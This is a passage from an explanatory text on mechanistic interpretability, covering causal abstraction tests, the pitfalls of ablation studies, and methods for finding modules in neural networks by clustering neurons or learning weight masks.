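Jonas and Kording suggest that someone understands a part of a system when they can describe it well enough to build a synthetic replacement for it. *Causal abstraction* makes this idea precise. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each variable in the algorithm corresponds to some part of the network, and changing that part affects the network's output in the same way that changing the variable affects the algorithm's output.

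Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, test this with *interchange interventions*, which move activations from one run of a network into another. They illustrate the method with a network that adds three numbers, a + b + c. Suppose a researcher believes that the network first computes s = a + b and then adds c, and thinks that a certain group of neurons holds s. The test has three steps:

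1. Run the network on (1, 2, 4). It outputs 7.
2. Run it on (3, 5, 0), which gives 8, and record the activations of the neurons that supposedly hold s. Here s should be 3 + 5 = 8.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 4) again, but replace the activations of those neurons with the recorded ones and let the rest of the network continue as usual.

The description predicts 8 + 4 = 12, which isn't the right answer for either input. Other results would help show what is wrong. If the output is still 7, the network isn't using those neurons. If it is 8, the swap has carried over c as well as a and b. If it is 9, which is 3 + 2 + 4, the neurons probably hold only a.

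One successful swap could be a coincidence, so Geiger and colleagues require the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs. With numbers from 0 to 9, there are a thousand inputs and a million ordered pairs. For larger tasks, researchers test a sample and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps that give the predicted output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if the score is 100 percent and an approximate one if it is lower.

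Geiger and colleagues also tested the method on networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences with several words like "every", "some" and "no". The natural algorithm compares matching words first, then phrases, then whole sentences. A model based on BERT, an early transformer, got 88 percent of the hardest test questions right, and swaps showed that it partly followed this algorithm. An older type of network got 46 percent right and showed no such structure.

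The neurons that hold a variable may also hold other things. In the earlier example, blending the twenty numbers that the digit readers pass to the adder makes each unit carry information about both digits. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to such cases. A researcher can test a set of directions instead of a set of neurons by converting the activations into new coordinates that separate the two digits, swapping the coordinates for one digit, and converting everything back.

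### What a match does and doesn't show

A consistent match shows that the network uses the information at the chosen place as the description predicts. *Probing*, which uses a separate classifier to read information out of the activations, gives weaker evidence because a probe can find information that has no effect on the output. Geiger and colleagues built a small network in which this happens.

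But a match doesn't show that the network has already done the addition. If the chosen neurons represent 3 and 5 separately and later neurons add them, every swap still gives the predicted answer. To check, a researcher could look for a smaller set of neurons or directions that represents only *a*. If swapping only that set gives 9, the network still represents the two numbers separately at that point.

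How researchers choose the coordinates also matters. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the conversion from activations to coordinates can be any reversible function, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. Roughly, if every input produces a different pattern of activations, a flexible enough conversion can identify the input from its pattern and relabel the pattern to suit the algorithm.

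Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this with a common test called *indirect object identification*. A model given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". They reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy with language models that couldn't do this task because their weights were still random. Allowing only linear conversions, which replace the activations with weighted sums of them, prevents this trivial result. But this restriction assumes that the network stores the information linearly, and there is evidence that networks don't always do so. Running the same search on an untrained network is a useful check, because if the method finds the algorithm there, the algorithm probably comes from the method itself.

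An average score can also fail to show which inputs a description fits. Suppose a description is exactly right for 90 percent of inputs, and a swap succeeds only when both inputs belong to that group. The score is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent, which a description that is slightly unreliable on all inputs could also get. To tell these cases apart, *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) groups inputs whose activations can replace each other successfully, then trains a classifier to assign new inputs to these groups. A researcher can then limit the description to the inputs it fits, or try to improve it for the others.

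Even a perfect score may not identify a single explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) points out that matching an algorithm is necessary but not sufficient for showing that the network implements it. The paper cites a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. If two algorithms pass, researchers need to find an intervention for which the algorithms predict different outputs.

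### How errors combine

Testing one module at a time can make an explanation look better than it is. Suppose the description of each module is right on 99 percent of inputs, the errors are independent, and the whole explanation is right only when every description in the chain is. The chance that a chain of n descriptions is right is

0.99ⁿ.

If each module's description is right 99 percent of the time and errors are independent, a chain of 10 descriptions is entirely right about 90 percent of the time, and a chain of 100 about 37 percent. For a chain of 100 to be right 90 percent of the time, each description would have to be right about 99.9 percent of the time.

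The descriptions' errors may not be independent. If 100 descriptions are each right on 99 percent of inputs, the whole chain is also right on 99 percent when they all fail on the same inputs, but it is wrong on every input when no two fail on the same one. Some errors also don't affect later modules. For example, a module that uses only whether a digit is odd is unaffected if an earlier description predicts a 1 instead of a 7. The combined effect of the errors can be measured by replacing all the modules with their descriptions at once and comparing the result with the original network.

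*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found this problem even in very small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. The paper used explanations of how the models work to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. Each step left a small, patternless error, and a proof has to allow for the worst way these errors could combine. The paper calls this a key obstacle and suggests estimating typical errors instead, though the bounds would then no longer be guaranteed.

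### A shorter description with little left over

Adding exceptions can make almost any description accurate. Someone could say that the adder adds digits except on a list of inputs, and extend the list whenever a test fails. Eventually the description would be as long as the neuron-level one, leaving no reason to use it.

Whether a short description exists depends on the network. Simon gives the example of a square of 64 letters in which the same small blocks repeat. He describes the whole square with 35 symbols by naming each block once and listing where the blocks go. If nothing in the square repeated or followed from anything else, the full list of letters would be its shortest description. Likewise, a network that uses one adding module in many tasks is easier to describe than one with a slightly different adder for each task.

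Researchers need to judge an explanation's accuracy and length together, so *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs. A better explanation should allow a proof that takes less computation and gives a bound closer to the model's true accuracy. Researchers can use these proofs to compare a short, rough explanation with a long, precise one, although so far the method has worked mainly on toy tasks.

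A description can also be short because it ignores much of the network. Arora and colleagues' faithfulness score measures how much an explanation leaves out. But the score is an average, so it can hide parts that matter only on rare inputs, which may be the ones a safety researcher cares about.

Researchers often don't say whether they think their list of parts is complete. *Position* (2026), a paper about unstated assumptions in interpretability, cites the best-known study of indirect object identification as an example. That study identified a set of attention heads in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, but didn't state that these were all the heads the model uses to find the indirect object's name. When one of them fails, other heads can become important.

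### Why ablation can mislead

Three of the heads in GPT-2 Small normally help to write the correct name, and at least eight others can act as backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the model prefers the correct name by the difference between its score and the wrong name's. The difference is 2.57 in the intact model, and removing all three main heads changes it by only 0.28. On its own, that result would suggest that the main heads hardly matter. But removing them together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

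The backups are also easy to miss, because a part that does nothing until another fails looks irrelevant when researchers test each part separately in the intact model. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each head's effect twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and look for heads whose effect grows. Given a randomly chosen known backup and a randomly chosen other head, their method ranks the backup higher 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that looked only at the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage didn't reveal the backups, so the result depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged.

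Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu offer a different explanation of what happens after an ablation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), they argue that the parts that seem to compensate were already active, pushing against the part that the researcher removed. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carry just over half of the preference for the correct verdict. The researchers varied the strength of the signal in those neurons, λ, from 1 in the intact model through 0, where the signal is gone, to −1, where it is reversed. They found that a later part's contribution to the correct verdict roughly follows a straight line:

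contribution = own + γλ,

where "own" is what the part contributes when the signal is gone and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. If own is 1 and γ is −3, the part lowers the score by 2 in the intact model and raises it by 1 when the signal is gone. It looks like a backup that has just switched on, but it has followed the same rule throughout.

A single ablation can't distinguish a part like this from a dormant backup, because it measures the part's response at only two signal strengths. A dormant backup would do nothing until the signal had fallen far enough. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to results at three signal strengths and used them to predict the results at two others, with a typical error of 9 percent of the part's range or less. Of 81 later parts, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those pushed against it. In GPT-2 Small, the rule held for seven of the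 ten heads they could test. These results are good evidence that much apparent repair works this way, but they don't rule out dormant backups elsewhere. In either case, removing one part understates how much the intact model relies on it.

Switching off a neuron can also introduce a misleading signal. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 for true statements and 2 for false ones, so 4 is neutral. Setting it to 0 moves it twice as far from neutral as a real false statement would. The model then behaves as it would given strong evidence that the statement was false. Setting the neuron to its average activation comes closer to removing the signal, but only if that average is near 4.

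Some of the damage may also come simply from disturbing the network. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) controls for this in an image model by comparing each ablation with other changes of the same size. One of these changes flips signs at random, which keeps the size of each number but destroys its relation to what the block computed. If the random change does as much damage as the ablation, the damage is little evidence of what the block does. The paper found that the compensation in this model depended on what the blocks computed.

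Ablation can also make a part seem more important than it is. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on a brain region involved in singing in zebra finches. Temporarily silencing the region disrupts the song at once, but birds with permanent damage to it recover their song. The sudden silencing disturbs other circuits that depend on the region's activity.

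A well-chosen series of ablations can still reveal how parts depend on each other. In mice, areas in both halves of the brain hold a plan for a movement during a short delay. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to the pattern for the planned movement, but when they silenced both, the pattern hadn't recovered by the end of the delay. Together, these results suggest that either side can hold the plan and restore it in the other, which researchers couldn't have learned by silencing only one side.

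### The level of explanation as a hypothesis

All these tests rely on the assumption that modules are a suitable level at which to explain the behaviour. Hu and colleagues argue that researchers should treat this as a hypothesis to test. They think researchers too often choose neurons, features or circuits in advance, get a promising result, and conclude that the network is organised at that level. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers can find neurons that respond selectively to one feature of a task, but they can still read that feature from the activity of the other cells alone. In some artificial networks, however, changing single neurons with clear meanings changes the output.

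Hu and colleagues propose testing a module by looking at neighbouring levels. A researcher could check whether a few of the module's neurons explain the behaviour just as well, in which case the rest of the module may be unnecessary. They could also check whether the behaviour depends on a pattern across a much larger group of neurons, in which case the module's boundary is probably in the wrong place. Different behaviours of the same network may need explanations at different levels.

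It also helps to compare networks and see what stays the same. Sun and Toneva compare the internal activations of two models to estimate whether they use the same algorithm, without first working out what it is. They tested this on transformers built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, using four algorithms that sort the list and two that count duplicates. On a scale where 1 means that two models are indistinguishable by this method, models that sorted in different ways scored 0.43 on average, while a sorting model and a counting model scored 0.01. Whether two sorting models have the same explanation therefore depends on how much detail the explanation needs.

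On indirect object identification, Sun and Toneva found high scores between models of different sizes within the GPT-2 family and within the Pythia family, but an average of only 0.13 between the two families. Earlier studies had found that larger models use more parts to carry out the same algorithm. For this task, one description of the algorithm's steps can apply to a whole family of models, but the heads that carry them out have to be identified separately for each model.

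## Finding modules by clustering neurons

Ablation and swapped activations can test a module, but someone has to propose the module first. The designer of the digit network knows the boundaries between its modules, but nobody knows them for an ordinary trained network. There are 2⁹⁹⁹ − 1 ways to divide 1,000 neurons into two groups, which is too many for guessing to work, so an algorithm has to generate candidate groups.

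In 2021, Filan and colleagues clustered neurons using only a network's weights, so their method doesn't require running the network or choosing examples to run it on. But the modules it finds are structural, and Béna and Goodman's experiments give good reason not to assume that such modules have separate functions.

### Turning a network into a graph

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by edges. Filan and colleagues make each neuron a node and set the strength of the edge between two neurons to the absolute value of the weight between them. Weights of 0.9 and −0.9 therefore both become edges of strength 0.9. The edges have no direction, and the graph doesn't include the biases.

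Image classifiers need an extra step because most of them are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021), which extended the method, treats all the copies of one detector, known as a channel, as a single node. The strength of the edge between two channels is the sum of the absolute values in the grid of weights that joins them.

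A good division of the graph has strong edges inside the groups and weak edges between them. Filan and colleagues measure this with the *normalised cut*, or n-cut. For groups X₁ to X_k,

n-cut = W(X₁, rest)/vol(X₁) + … + W(X_k, rest)/vol(X_k).

Here W(X, rest) is the total strength of the edges that leave group X. The volume, vol(X), is the sum over the group's neurons of the strengths of all their edges, so an edge inside the group counts twice, once for each end. Lower scores are better. (Hod and colleagues put a factor of one half in front, which halves every score and changes no comparison.)

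Each group's term in the n-cut is the chance that a walker inside the group leaves it on the next step, if the walker chooses each edge with a probability proportional to its strength. With k groups, the n-cut lies between 0 and k. It is about k − 1 if the groups are equal and unrelated to where the edges are.

Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, and two hidden neurons, c and d. The weights a–c and b–d are 0.9, and the weights a–d and b–c are 0.1. The edge weights at each node add up to 1, so any pair of nodes has a volume of 2.

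| Groups | Strength of edges between groups | n-cut |
|---|---|---|
| {a, c} and {b, d} | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.2/2 + 0.2/2 = 0.2 |
| {a, d} and {b, c} | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 | 1.8/2 + 1.8/2 = 1.8 |
| {a, b} and {c, d} | 2.0 | 2.0/2 + 2.0/2 = 2.0 |
| {a} and {b, c, d} | 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 | 1.0/1 + 1.0/3 = 1.33 |

The best division keeps the neurons joined by each of the two strong weights together. The last row shows why the formula divides by volume. In a large graph, the cut with the lowest total weight often splits off one weakly connected neuron, which isn't an interesting module. But all of a single neuron's edges leave its group, so its cut equals its volume and it adds 1 to the n-cut.

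### Spectral clustering

There are only seven ways to divide four nodes into two groups, so a person can check them all. For large networks, no known algorithm is guaranteed to find the best division in a reasonable time. Filan and colleagues use *spectral clustering*, which solves an easier problem and then rounds the solution to get a division.

In the easier problem, a neuron doesn't have to belong to one group or the other. It gets a number u, which can take any value, and the algorithm looks for numbers that differ as little as possible across strong edges. It minimises

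Σ wᵢⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ)² / Σ dᵢuᵢ²,

where wᵢⱼ is the strength of the edge between neurons i and j, and dᵢ is the total strength of the edges at neuron i. Giving every neuron the same number would make this zero without dividing anything, so the numbers must also average zero when each counts in proportion to dᵢ.

In the small example, the solution is +1 for a and c and −1 for b and d. The two strong edges add nothing to the numerator, and each weak edge adds 0.1 × 2² = 0.4. The result is 0.8/4 = 0.2, the same as the n-cut. The easier problem includes every division into two groups as a special case, so no such division of these four nodes can score below 0.2.

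The numbers are rarely so tidy in a real network. To find k groups, the algorithm computes k eigenvectors of a matrix built from the graph. Each neuron then has k coordinates, one from each eigenvector, and the standard k-means method sorts the neurons into k groups of nearby points. This usually gives a good division but not always the best one.

The researcher has to choose the number of groups, k. Hod and colleagues used 16 for small and medium networks and 32 for large ones, and their results for one medium-sized network were much the same with 8 or 12. But spectral clustering returns k groups for any network, even one with random weights.

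### Comparing with shuffled weights

An n-cut is hard to interpret by itself because a network's layers lower it. Suppose a network has ten layers of equal size, each connected only to the layers next to it, and all its weights are the same, so it has clearly learned nothing from training. If the first five layers form one group and the last five form another, each group has four sets of connections inside it and shares one set with the other group. The n-cut is 1/9 + 1/9, or about 0.22, which looks almost as good as the 0.2 in the small example.

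Filan and colleagues therefore shuffle the weights within each layer, cluster the shuffled network in the same way, and repeat this many times. Each shuffled network has the same layers as the trained one and the same weights in each layer, including the zeros. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than nearly all of them, the reason must be where training put the weights.

The four-node example fails this test. There are six ways to arrange two weights of 0.9 and two of 0.1. Two of them pair each input with its own hidden neuron and score 0.2. The other four attach both strong weights to the same node, and their best score is about 1.05. A third of all shuffles score as low as the original, so a score of 0.2 is no evidence that anything has organised these weights. A low score would be surprising only in a larger network, which has many more possible arrangements.

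Filan and colleagues found that trained networks typically have lower n-cuts than randomly initialised ones, and often lower n-cuts than the same networks with their weights shuffled. The comparison with shuffled networks is more informative because shuffling keeps the same weight values. Training tends to produce a few large weights among many small ones, and a network with that mixture may be easier to divide wherever the large weights are.

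An earlier version, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), concentrated on MLPs trained on small images and pruned by removing their weakest weights. Pruning alone does not guarantee that a network will have groups, because some very sparse graphs, known as expanders, have no good division. The comparison with shuffled networks also accounts for sparsity, since they are just as sparse as the originals. The networks were much easier to divide when trained with *dropout*, a common technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step.

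Even so, the paper calls the networks rather monolithic in absolute terms. A difference can be statistically significant but small. Suppose a network with 12 groups scores 10 and all its shuffles score 11. A walker in the trained network then leaves its group on five steps out of six, compared with eleven out of twelve in the shuffled ones. With walkers leaving that often, the trained network's groups are not nearly decomposable in Simon's sense.

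Filan and colleagues also trained networks on pairs of images, a task that seems to invite separate modules, but the results were not conclusive. Hod and colleagues later got clearer results by training MLPs on the same task as the digit network and examining the clusters themselves. For each cluster in the first layer, they mapped how its neurons' activity correlated with each pixel. Almost every cluster correlated more strongly with one half of the image, a pattern that was much weaker in random groups of the same size. The networks thus seem to have developed something like separate modules for reading the left and right digits, at least in the first layer. The maps don't show where the digits are added, or whether a single module adds them.

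The results were mixed for large image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. Part of their apparent clusterability comes from depth, as in the ten-layer example. Most of the large convolutional networks still had lower n-cuts than their shuffled versions, so architecture doesn't fully explain their clusterability. We can't confidently say the same of ResNets, a popular design in which connections also skip over layers. The researchers also found training methods that make networks easier to divide, but these create modules rather than find existing ones.

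### What the weights don't show

Taking absolute values counts a strong inhibiting connection as strong, which is reasonable because a neuron that can silence another affects it. But it also discards the signs, which matter when connections combine. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and their connections to a third have weights of 0.9 and −0.9. Their contributions cancel, so together they never affect the third neuron, but the graph still joins each of them to it with a strong edge.

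*Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) keeps the signs of the connections when it clusters recurrent networks, in which neurons feed back to each other. It scores a division into groups by how far the positive connections inside groups exceed chance, minus how far the negative ones do. A group therefore scores well when its neurons excite each other. That may suit some networks, but it would be wrong for a digit reader in which the neuron for 7 suppresses the neuron for 1, since those two neurons belong to the same module because they compete.

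A more basic difficulty is that two networks can compute the same function but have different graphs. Tripling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias triples its activation. If its outgoing weights are also divided by three, later neurons receive the same input as before, so the network's output is unchanged for every input.

The change can move the neuron into a different module. Suppose a chain of five units, joined by four weights of 1, is split into two groups. The middle unit fits equally well in either group, with an n-cut of 0.53. After the rescaling, its incoming weight is 3 and its outgoing weight is 1/3, so the n-cut is 0.18 if it joins the group before it and 1.13 if it joins the group after it. Rescaling in the other direction swaps the two scores. The rescaling therefore determines which group the n-cut clearly favours, even though it doesn't change the network's behaviour.

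Shuffling doesn't solve this, because rescaling the network changes its shuffled versions too. Training may reduce the problem in practice, because many training methods penalise the sum of the squared weights. This penalty is smallest when a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have equal sums of squares. That determines one scaling, but there is no particular reason it should be the right one for finding modules.

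### Grouping neurons by activity

The alternative is to run the network on examples and group neurons whose activations are correlated. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change these correlations, and neither does a pair of connections that cancel each other out. However, the groups depend on the examples, and two neurons can be active together even if they are unrelated.

*Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation* (Watanabe, 2018) describes each hidden neuron by its correlation with every input and every output. In a network that classifies 14-by-14-pixel images of handwritten digits, each neuron has 196 correlations with pixels and 10 with digits. Neurons with similar correlations go in the same cluster, and the cluster's average correlations show which inputs it responds to and which outputs it is correlated with.

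These correlations keep their signs, but Watanabe treats two neurons as alike if one's list of correlations is the other's with every sign flipped. This makes sense for the networks in the study, whose neurons use a smooth S-shaped function instead of ReLU. Flipping the sign of such a neuron's input changes its activation from a to 1 − a, and later weights and biases can undo that exactly. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for all negative inputs, so flipping the sign of its input changes what information it passes on.

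Watanabe doesn't choose the number of clusters in advance. The method starts with each neuron in a cluster of its own and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the variation inside clusters. For clusters with m and n neurons, the added variation is

mn/(m + n) × (distance between their averages)².

The penalty for merging two single neurons is therefore half the squared distance between them, while for two clusters of ten at the same distance it is five times the squared distance. The merges form a tree that runs from single neurons to the whole layer.

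With four clusters, one responded to dark pixels in the shape of a 6 and light pixels in the shape of a 7, and its activity rose with the answer "6" and fell with "7". Another cluster was harder to interpret. It responded negatively to a region shaped like a 9 and positively to the rest of the image, and its activity rose with the answers "2" and "6" and fell with "0", "4" and "9". This cluster divided, and one of its parts then split again, but the second split added little because it produced one cluster that did almost the same thing as before and one that had no correlation above 0.2 with any answer.

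A second network predicted the prices of taro, radish and carrots in Japan from prices over the previous 36 months. One of its three main clusters relied on prices from one month, one year, two years and three years earlier, so it had apparently learned a seasonal pattern. Another used nearly all the months about equally. All three had similar correlations with the predictions and differed mainly in the information they used.

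Watanabe calls the correlations "effects", but they don't establish cause. Watanabe also says there is no way to determine which clustering criterion is best, because nobody can define interpretability mathematically. With the tree, a reader doesn't have to choose one number of clusters, but still has to decide which branches mean something.

### Similar inputs or similar effects

Watanabe puts a neuron's relations to inputs and outputs in the same list. Lange and colleagues kept them apart and asked whether they lead to the same clusters. They used four measures of how similar two neurons are:

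| Measure | Two neurons are similar if | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | their activations rise and fall together across examples | inputs |
| Input sensitivity | the same small changes to an image affect both | inputs |
| Output sensitivity | small changes to either affect the same outputs | effects |
| Loss Hessian | changing one alters how much the other affects the error | effects |

Each measure comes in two versions, with and without a correction for neurons that are unusually active or influential. For each of the eight versions, the researchers looked for the division of a layer into groups that gave the highest Q, now calculated from the similarity between neurons in the same group instead of their connections. They did this for 249 networks trained on handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and for 500 untrained ones.

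Clustering by covariance and clustering by output sensitivity can give very different results, as the pair-by-pair adder in the digit network shows. When the digits are clear, no two of its 100 neurons are ever active together. If all pairs of digits are also equally common, every two neurons have the same covariance, −0.0001, so covariance gives no basis for grouping them. But ten neurons feed each of the ten outputs. For example, the neurons for (7, 5), (3, 9) and (4, 8) all feed the output "2". Clustering by output sensitivity therefore gives ten perfectly separate groups, with a Q of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

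Lange and colleagues found a similar disagreement in their trained networks. The measures based on inputs mostly agreed with each other about which neurons belonged together, and so did the measures based on effects, but the two families agreed little with each other. The researchers had expected all eight measures to give similar answers. Training narrowed the gap only slightly. Much of the agreement among the measures based on effects was already present in untrained networks, so that part can't come from learning. The agreement among the measures based on inputs appeared only with training.

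A network may therefore have no single set of modules for an algorithm to find. Someone looking for the neurons that recognise a loop at the top of a digit should group neurons by inputs, while someone looking for those that produce a wrong answer should group them by effects. However, as Lange and colleagues acknowledge, reading handwritten digits may have no natural modular solution, and the two kinds of cluster might agree better on a task that has one.

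They were also surprised by dropout. They had predicted that it would spread functions over many neurons and lower Q, but it raised Q more than anything else they tried. The number of clusters hardly changed, but the neurons within a cluster became near-copies of each other, perhaps because a network that may lose any neuron at any moment works better with spares. Lange and colleagues think this may also explain why dropout lowers the n-cut. If so, some of the best scores in this research come from redundancy, since a cluster of twenty copies of one neuron scores very well but does no more than that one neuron.

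### Clustering language models

*Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) clusters neurons in three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Its method, ULCMOD, groups neurons and texts at the same time. It starts with a table that has a row for each neuron and a column for each text. Each entry records how strongly the neuron responds to the text, averaged over tokens and adjusted so that neurons that are generally more active don't dominate. ULCMOD then tries to divide the neurons and texts into K matching groups, so that each group of neurons responds strongly to its own group of texts.

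The score for a division is the average activation inside the groups multiplied by a measure of balance,

B = K / (1/(n₁m₁) + … + 1/(n_K m_K)),

where group k has n_k neurons and m_k texts. Without this factor, the method tends to produce one huge module and many tiny ones. Suppose there are 200 neurons, 200 texts and two modules. If each module has 100 of both, B is 10,000. If one has 190 of both and the other has 10, B falls to about 200. The factor works well as a remedy, but it also builds in an assumption that a model's functions are of similar size, and there is no obvious reason why French spelling should occupy as many neurons as programming.

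The algorithm starts with an ordinary clustering. It then moves each neuron in turn to the module that gives the highest score, does the same for each text, and repeats both steps until no neuron or text moves.

Yu and colleagues compared ULCMOD with five standard clustering methods. ULCMOD always achieved the highest score, but it is designed to maximise that score. A more independent test used only a text's average activation in each module to predict its category, such as mathematics or translation. ULCMOD did better on this test too, though mostly by small margins. With ten modules in the largest model, a simple classifier was right 75 percent of the time using ULCMOD's modules and 73 percent using those from the best of the other methods. With five modules, the figures were 60 and 52.5 percent.

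The modules have recognisable subjects, which Yu and colleagues named by asking a language model to summarise the texts that activated each module most. As K increased, broad modules split into more specialised ones. For example, a module for algorithmic programming at K = 10 was replaced at K = 20 by several modules, including one for code analysis and debugging and another for software and system programming. Modules for information retrieval were mostly in early layers, while those for mathematics and code extended into later ones.

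But a module's subject doesn't show what its neurons do. A module labelled "mathematics" contains neurons that are active when the text is mathematical, and these could include some that add, some that recognise Greek letters and some that prepare to write an equals sign. The method also puts each neuron in exactly one module, so a neuron that adds both prices and dates would have to go with one subject or the other, although Yu and colleagues suggest that one could look for secondary memberships afterwards. The main experiments show that activity in these models is organised by topic. They don't compare the modules with random groups of neurons or switch any modules off, so they don't show whether the models need the mathematics module to do mathematics.

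Other attempts on language models give reasons for caution. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) uses signed correlations to look for groups among the 4,096 units of the residual stream in OLMo3-7B, an open model. It compares four ways of finding groups in the same graphs, and their results differ more than threefold on every measure, so the choice of algorithm can matter a great deal. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) studies how models handle rare tokens, using correlations across 1,000 contexts and two clustering methods, and reports no clustering. Neurons can evidently contribute to the same kind of work without forming a group that these methods can detect.

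### Testing clusters against random groups

Hod and colleagues checked most thoroughly whether clusters have a function. They clustered the neurons of several image classifiers in four ways, using either weights or correlations in activity, and either the whole network or one layer at a time. They then split each cluster by layer, because neurons at different depths tend to do different things, and compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

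Hod and colleagues tested whether clusters were *important*, meaning that ablating them greatly lowers the network's accuracy, and *coherent*, meaning that their neurons respond to the same thing. To measure coherence, they used feature visualisation, in which an algorithm adjusts an image step by step until it excites the chosen neurons as strongly as possible. If one image can excite the whole cluster, its neurons probably detect related features. They also checked whether ablating a cluster hurt some classes, such as dogs or trucks, much more than others, and whether the network confidently assigned the visualisation to a single class.

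To combine the results for a network, they ranked each cluster among its 19 random rivals and turned the rank into a percentile p, from 0.025 for first place to 0.975 for last. The *Fisher statistic* is the average of −log p over all n clusters:

−(1/n)(log p₁ + … + log pₙ).

If clusters are no different from random groups, all 20 ranks are equally likely, and the average is 0.98. If every cluster ranked first, the average would be 3.69.

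The statistic gives far more weight to first places than to last places. If half the clusters came first and half came last, it would be (3.69 + 0.03)/2 = 1.86, well above chance, even though half the clusters were as unimportant as they could be. Hod and colleagues therefore also report how the typical cluster compares with the average random group, on a scale where 1 means that they are equal. These are the results for clusters based on the weights of the whole network:

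| Network and images | Importance statistic (chance 0.98) | Typical importance (random group 1) | Visualisation statistic (chance 0.98) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, handwritten digits | 2.13 | 1.12 | 1.32 |
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 1.29 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| VGG, small photographs | 1.50 | 0.68 | 1.46 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 1.72 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | not measured |

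VGG-16, a convolutional network with a simple chain of layers, gives the clearest result. Its importance statistic of 2.54 is far above chance, and its typical cluster is also more important than a random group. A value of 1.21 on this scale corresponds to roughly one and a half times the damage expected from a random group.

In ResNet18, by contrast, the typical cluster is no more important than a random group. An unusual number of its clusters are still very important, as its above-chance statistic of 1.42 shows. The other three ways of clustering give the same results. In the VGG network trained on small photographs, removing the typical cluster does only about half as much damage as removing a random group. In both networks, only a few of the clusters are worth studying.

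Clusters based on weights did about as well overall as clusters based on activity, although Hod and colleagues had thought that a method that never runs the network might do worse. The visualisation scores are a rather easy test for clusters based on activity, because the neurons in each cluster have correlated activity and it is unsurprising that one image can excite them all. Clusters based on weights don't have this advantage, but for VGG-16 they scored 1.72 and 1.90, about the same as those based on activity.

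Redundancy could explain some of this, since near-copies of a neuron would end up in the same cluster and respond to the same image. Hod and colleagues checked by training the medium-sized VGG network without dropout or a penalty on large weights, which should leave fewer copies. Under most clustering methods, the typical cluster became somewhat more important relative to a random group. For example, the weight-based clusters of the whole network went from 0.68 to 1.03. Redundancy therefore doesn't seem to explain all of the result.

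The clusters were not coherent with respect to classes. In VGG-16, ablating a cluster spread the damage more evenly across classes than ablating a random group did, and the test statistic was 0.49, well below chance. The only high score was 2.12, for the VGG network on small photographs, but even there the typical cluster was less specific to a class than a random group.

The clusters may still have specific functions. A group of neurons that detects fur or curved edges would help the network recognise many classes, so losing it would probably hurt performance on all of them. But losing something as general as a power supply would have the same effect. The visualisation scores are some evidence for the first explanation, but they aren't conclusive because they show only that a cluster's neurons have something in common.

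Hod and colleagues offer a way to screen networks for groups that deserve a closer look. They don't identify what any cluster does or how the clusters are related, and they can't guarantee that a person will be able to understand an important and coherent cluster. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* had already ablated modules singly and in pairs to see which depended on which, but it reports almost no understanding of what the modules do. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025) tried clustering by weights and by gradients, which measure how small changes affect the error, and found that neither helped with modularity.

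An importance score can also be too low if another cluster can take over the work, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 Small. A swapping test requires predicting what the output should become, so nobody can run one on these clusters until someone proposes what the clusters do. Without such a proposal, nobody can say whether the links between clusters have short descriptions either. The n-cut measures only how strong those links are.

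## Finding the weights a task needs

Clustering produces groups of neurons, and someone then has to work out what each group does. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) instead choose the function first, such as adding two numbers, and then search a trained network for the weights that carry it out.

### Learning which weights to keep

The researchers train a network as usual and then freeze its weights. They choose examples that need only the target function, such as addition problems for a network that can also multiply, and then use these examples to learn a *mask*, which keeps each weight or sets it to zero. The module consists of the weights the mask keeps.

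A network with N weights has 2ᴺ possible masks, so nobody can try them all. Instead, each weight gets an adjustable number lᵢ, and the probability of keeping the weight is

pᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−lᵢ)).

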